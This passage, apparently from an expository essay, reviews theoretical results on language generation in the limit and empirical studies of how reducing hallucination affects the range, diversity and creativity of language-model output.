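Still, the database system is not much use as an assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, and that the real trade-off is between avoiding hallucination and guaranteeing answers over a large domain.

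A variant of the diagonal argument illustrates this trade-off. Suppose a system reads the code of any program and, within a finite time, either predicts whether the program will print "yes" or "no", or abstains. We can then write a program that runs the system on the program's own code and prints the opposite of the prediction, or "yes" if the system abstains. Any prediction the system makes about this program is false. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain, even though running the program would reveal the answer. When a system can abstain, diagonalisation still limits how much it can answer but no longer forces it to produce falsehoods.

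### Generating from valid examples

Other work, on generating new text, bears more directly on range. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between a generator and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. The adversary secretly picks one language from a list that the generator also has. It then reveals that language's strings one at a time, in any order, so that each string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback on whether its output is valid. The generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

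*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives a simple list of candidates that uses whole numbers in place of strings. One candidate contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others contains every number from some starting point upwards, such as 5, 6, 7 and so on.

Suppose the adversary has revealed 7, 5 and 9. The language may start at 5, at 4 or at −1,000, or it may have no starting point. The generator can safely output 10, because every remaining candidate contains it. Outputting 4 is risky because it is invalid if the language starts at 5, even though infinitely many of the remaining candidates contain it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this kind of error to hallucination, because the output belongs to a language that fits the evidence but not to the actual one. The sampling view explains an invented birthday in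 a very similar way, with possible worlds in place of candidate languages.

Gold and Angluin had shown that a learner usually can't work out which candidate the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is still possible for every list of candidates numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner can't always succeed by using the first candidate that fits the examples and moving on when an example contradicts it. If an early candidate contains the true language and other strings, no example will ever contradict it, so the learner will never move past it.

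Their algorithm therefore selects narrow candidates. It works down the list and keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits them. It then generates from the last candidate it kept. Eventually the examples rule out every candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain it. From then on, the algorithm always keeps the true language, and any candidate it keeps further down the list lies inside the true language, so everything it generates belongs to the true language.

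Nothing indicates when the generator has reached that point, and for an infinite list the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. The algorithm also loses range in avoiding invalid output. If the language contains all whole numbers, the algorithm eventually restricts itself, at each stage, to candidates that exclude infinitely many valid numbers.

### Valid output or full range

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss is often unavoidable. They required a generator to be able to produce every valid string it had not seen, and no invalid ones. If a learner can't identify the true language from the examples, no generator of a broad type can meet both requirements, however many examples it receives. This type includes every system that writes one token at a time, even one that can call tools such as a code interpreter.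 *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) then proved the impossibility for any generator, but only on one specially built list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues extended this result to every list on which identification fails.

An example with the integers shows how such a proof works. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The language might start at 0, so the generator must eventually settle on exactly the numbers from 0 upwards. Once it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped. The generator must now settle on the numbers from −1 upwards, after which the adversary reveals −2, and so on. If the generator ever fails to settle, the adversary keeps going upwards and the generator has failed for that language. If it always settles, the adversary ends up revealing every integer, so the true language contains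 all of them, but the generator has repeatedly returned to a range that leaves out infinitely many.

Tolerating a few omissions helps only in special cases. Suppose one candidate language contains all the positive whole numbers and each of the others lacks a single number. A generator can offer every unseen number except the lowest unseen one. If the language lacks a number, the generator eventually excludes exactly that number. If the language contains every number, the generator excludes only one valid number at any time. No similar method works for the earlier list or for the regular languages, which are far simpler than English and are sets of strings that a very simple machine can recognise.

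The requirement of full range doesn't fit real models well. At temperature 1, a language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it can produce any string. By these definitions it has full range and hallucinates, as would a model that erred once in a billion answers. In practice, the total probability of invalid strings matters more than whether the model can produce them. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how much of a language a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate.

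### What negative examples change

The impossibility results hold when the generator sees only valid strings. If the adversary must also reveal the invalid strings, labeled as such, a generator can achieve full range without hallucination for every numbered list of candidates. In the whole-number example, learning that 5 is valid and 4 is not is enough to identify the correct candidate. Even the obvious strategy now works, because the labels will eventually rule out any candidate that is too broad.

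Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback. A later paper (2025) shares its main title, *Language Generation in the Limit*, with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's. It lets the generator query whether particular strings are valid, and proves that unlimited queries make generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages where it would otherwise be impossible.

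Feedback from raters helps less with facts that follow no pattern. If a rater tells a model that Ruth Pargeter was not born on 3 July, 364 dates remain. Such corrections can teach the model to stop guessing the birthdays of little-known people, but they teach it the actual dates very slowly.

Abstention helps less than negative examples. A generator that could abstain would avoid the risk of outputting 4 when it was invalid, but it would still never produce 4 when it was valid. A label showing whether 4 is valid can prevent the error without this loss of range.

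### How much range a generator can keep

Later work measures how much of a language the generator covers instead of requiring all of it. With the valid strings in a fixed order, the measure is the share of the first n that the generator ever produces, as n grows. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm achieves a share of zero in some cases, but a better algorithm achieves at least one half for every numbered list of languages, and no algorithm can guarantee more. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), an adversary reveals only part of the language. If the examples make up a share α of the language, the generator can still produce a share of at least α/2.

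The limit of one half is unrelated to hallucination. The generator gets no credit for strings that the adversary reveals first, and the adversary can get to about every other string first even if the generator knows the language perfectly. If the generator may output nine strings for each example, the benchmark rises from one half to nine tenths. By this measure, the generator can avoid invalid output without losing any range.

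A good average can still hide large gaps. Suppose the language consists of the positive whole numbers, and a generator skips the k numbers after 10ᵏ for every k. It loses almost nothing on average, but its gaps grow without limit. A similar gap in a language model might be a topic or style that it almost never produces. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require coverage within every sufficiently large region. The best possible guarantee then depends on the list of candidates, and can be anything from zero to one half.

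They also place strings in a space with several dimensions, as language models do when they represent text as lists of numbers. In such a space, a generator that does as well as possible for one target language may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which languages matter most.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, examine what a generator gains if it may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For collections that can be put in a numbered list, this does not affect whether generation is possible, since finitely many errors are enough. It can matter for larger collections, because for every error rate above zero, they construct one that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower rate.

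They also construct a collection for which a generator can stop making errors but covers a share of zero, and no amount of hallucination raises that share. This is good evidence against a general trade-off between hallucination and range, because a generator can hallucinate more without gaining any range.

### Fewer answers

An assistant can lose range in several ways. It can give fewer answers, as when it declines to give Pargeter's birthday. It can give as many answers as before but with less variety, as when it tells everybody the same joke about coffee. It can also give varied answers that contain no new ideas, as when it describes a familiar battery in a hundred different ways. A method for reducing hallucination could cause any of these losses without the others.

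A model that abstains more often withholds some correct answers. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 removed some right answers along with many more wrong ones. In a small test of older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructions to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. Most people asking about a drug dose would accept these losses to avoid wrong answers, but someone brainstorming might not.

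### Less varied answers

Post-training can reduce variety even when it isn't meant to reduce hallucination. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained on example responses with models trained further on human preferences. The preference-trained models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their output was much less varied.

In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues traced part of this loss to the people who rate responses, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. They also proposed verbalised sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, because the most typical reply to that request is a set of different jokes, whereas the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a popular one. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and it did not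 reduce factual accuracy in their tests.

So at least some of the variety survives post-training, and users can recover it without accepting more errors. The same kind of request could even show readers when an assistant doesn't know the answer. A well-calibrated assistant asked to list five possible birthdays for Pargeter would give each a probability of about 0.3 per cent. Current assistants may not state their probabilities that accurately, because post-training tends to make them overconfident.

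Raising the temperature is a cruder way to get variety. In 2024, Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested whether temperature is the "creativity parameter" it is often called, by having one model write stories from a fixed prompt at different temperatures. Higher temperatures were weakly correlated with novelty and more strongly correlated with incoherence.

This may be because a higher temperature favours unlikely tokens whether or not they are any good. Suppose that at temperature 1, 100 sensible tokens share 99 per cent of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1 per cent equally. At temperature 1.5, the unsuitable tokens come up 27 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes a model's guesses vary less but doesn't stop it from guessing.

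### Fewer new ideas

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
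- DoLa compares the predictions of a late layer of the network with those of an earlier one, and favours tokens that gained probability in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation adds relevant documents to the prompt, in this case the three best-matching passages from a programming collection.

The researchers distinguished convergent creativity (solving a problem within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing different or unusual ideas). Their programming test has 199 competition problems and bans more and more techniques. A program's divergent score is the share of its techniques that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions. In the story test, models revise a story to satisfy up to 39 constraints. The divergent score there measures how rarely sequences of two to four words repeat.

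The table gives the change in divergent scores compared with the same models without the method.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2 to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen; −3 to +2% for Mistral | +5 to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly between −2.5 and −0.5% | As low as −8% for Llama 1B; about −3 to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral |
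| Retrieval | Between −5 and +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

Convergent scores hardly changed with any method. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because writing questions leads the model to consider alternatives, though they didn't test this explanation. Retrieval may have had little effect because the collection held tutorials and documentation, while the problems were phrased as short narratives.

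The results are evidence against the simple rule that less hallucination means less creativity. They are weaker than the paper's title suggests, though, because the study reports no hallucination rates, so it doesn't show whether Chain of Verification reduced errors on these tasks. A made-up story also contains few facts to get wrong. The divergent scores are a loose measure of ideas, since a program gets credit for unusual techniques even if it doesn't work, and a story gets credit for varied wording. A better experiment would train versions of one model to hallucinate at different rates, then count how many of each version's new ideas passed checking.

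Banerjee and colleagues found a possible reason for DoLa's effect. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would produce an unusual solution. The most informative layers were mostly early ones, which DoLa's comparison suppresses. When they strengthened the five most informative layers and weakened the five least informative, divergent scores rose in the Llama and Qwen models and convergent scores did not fall. DoLa may therefore reduce creativity because of the layers it suppresses, and not because it makes the model more accurate.
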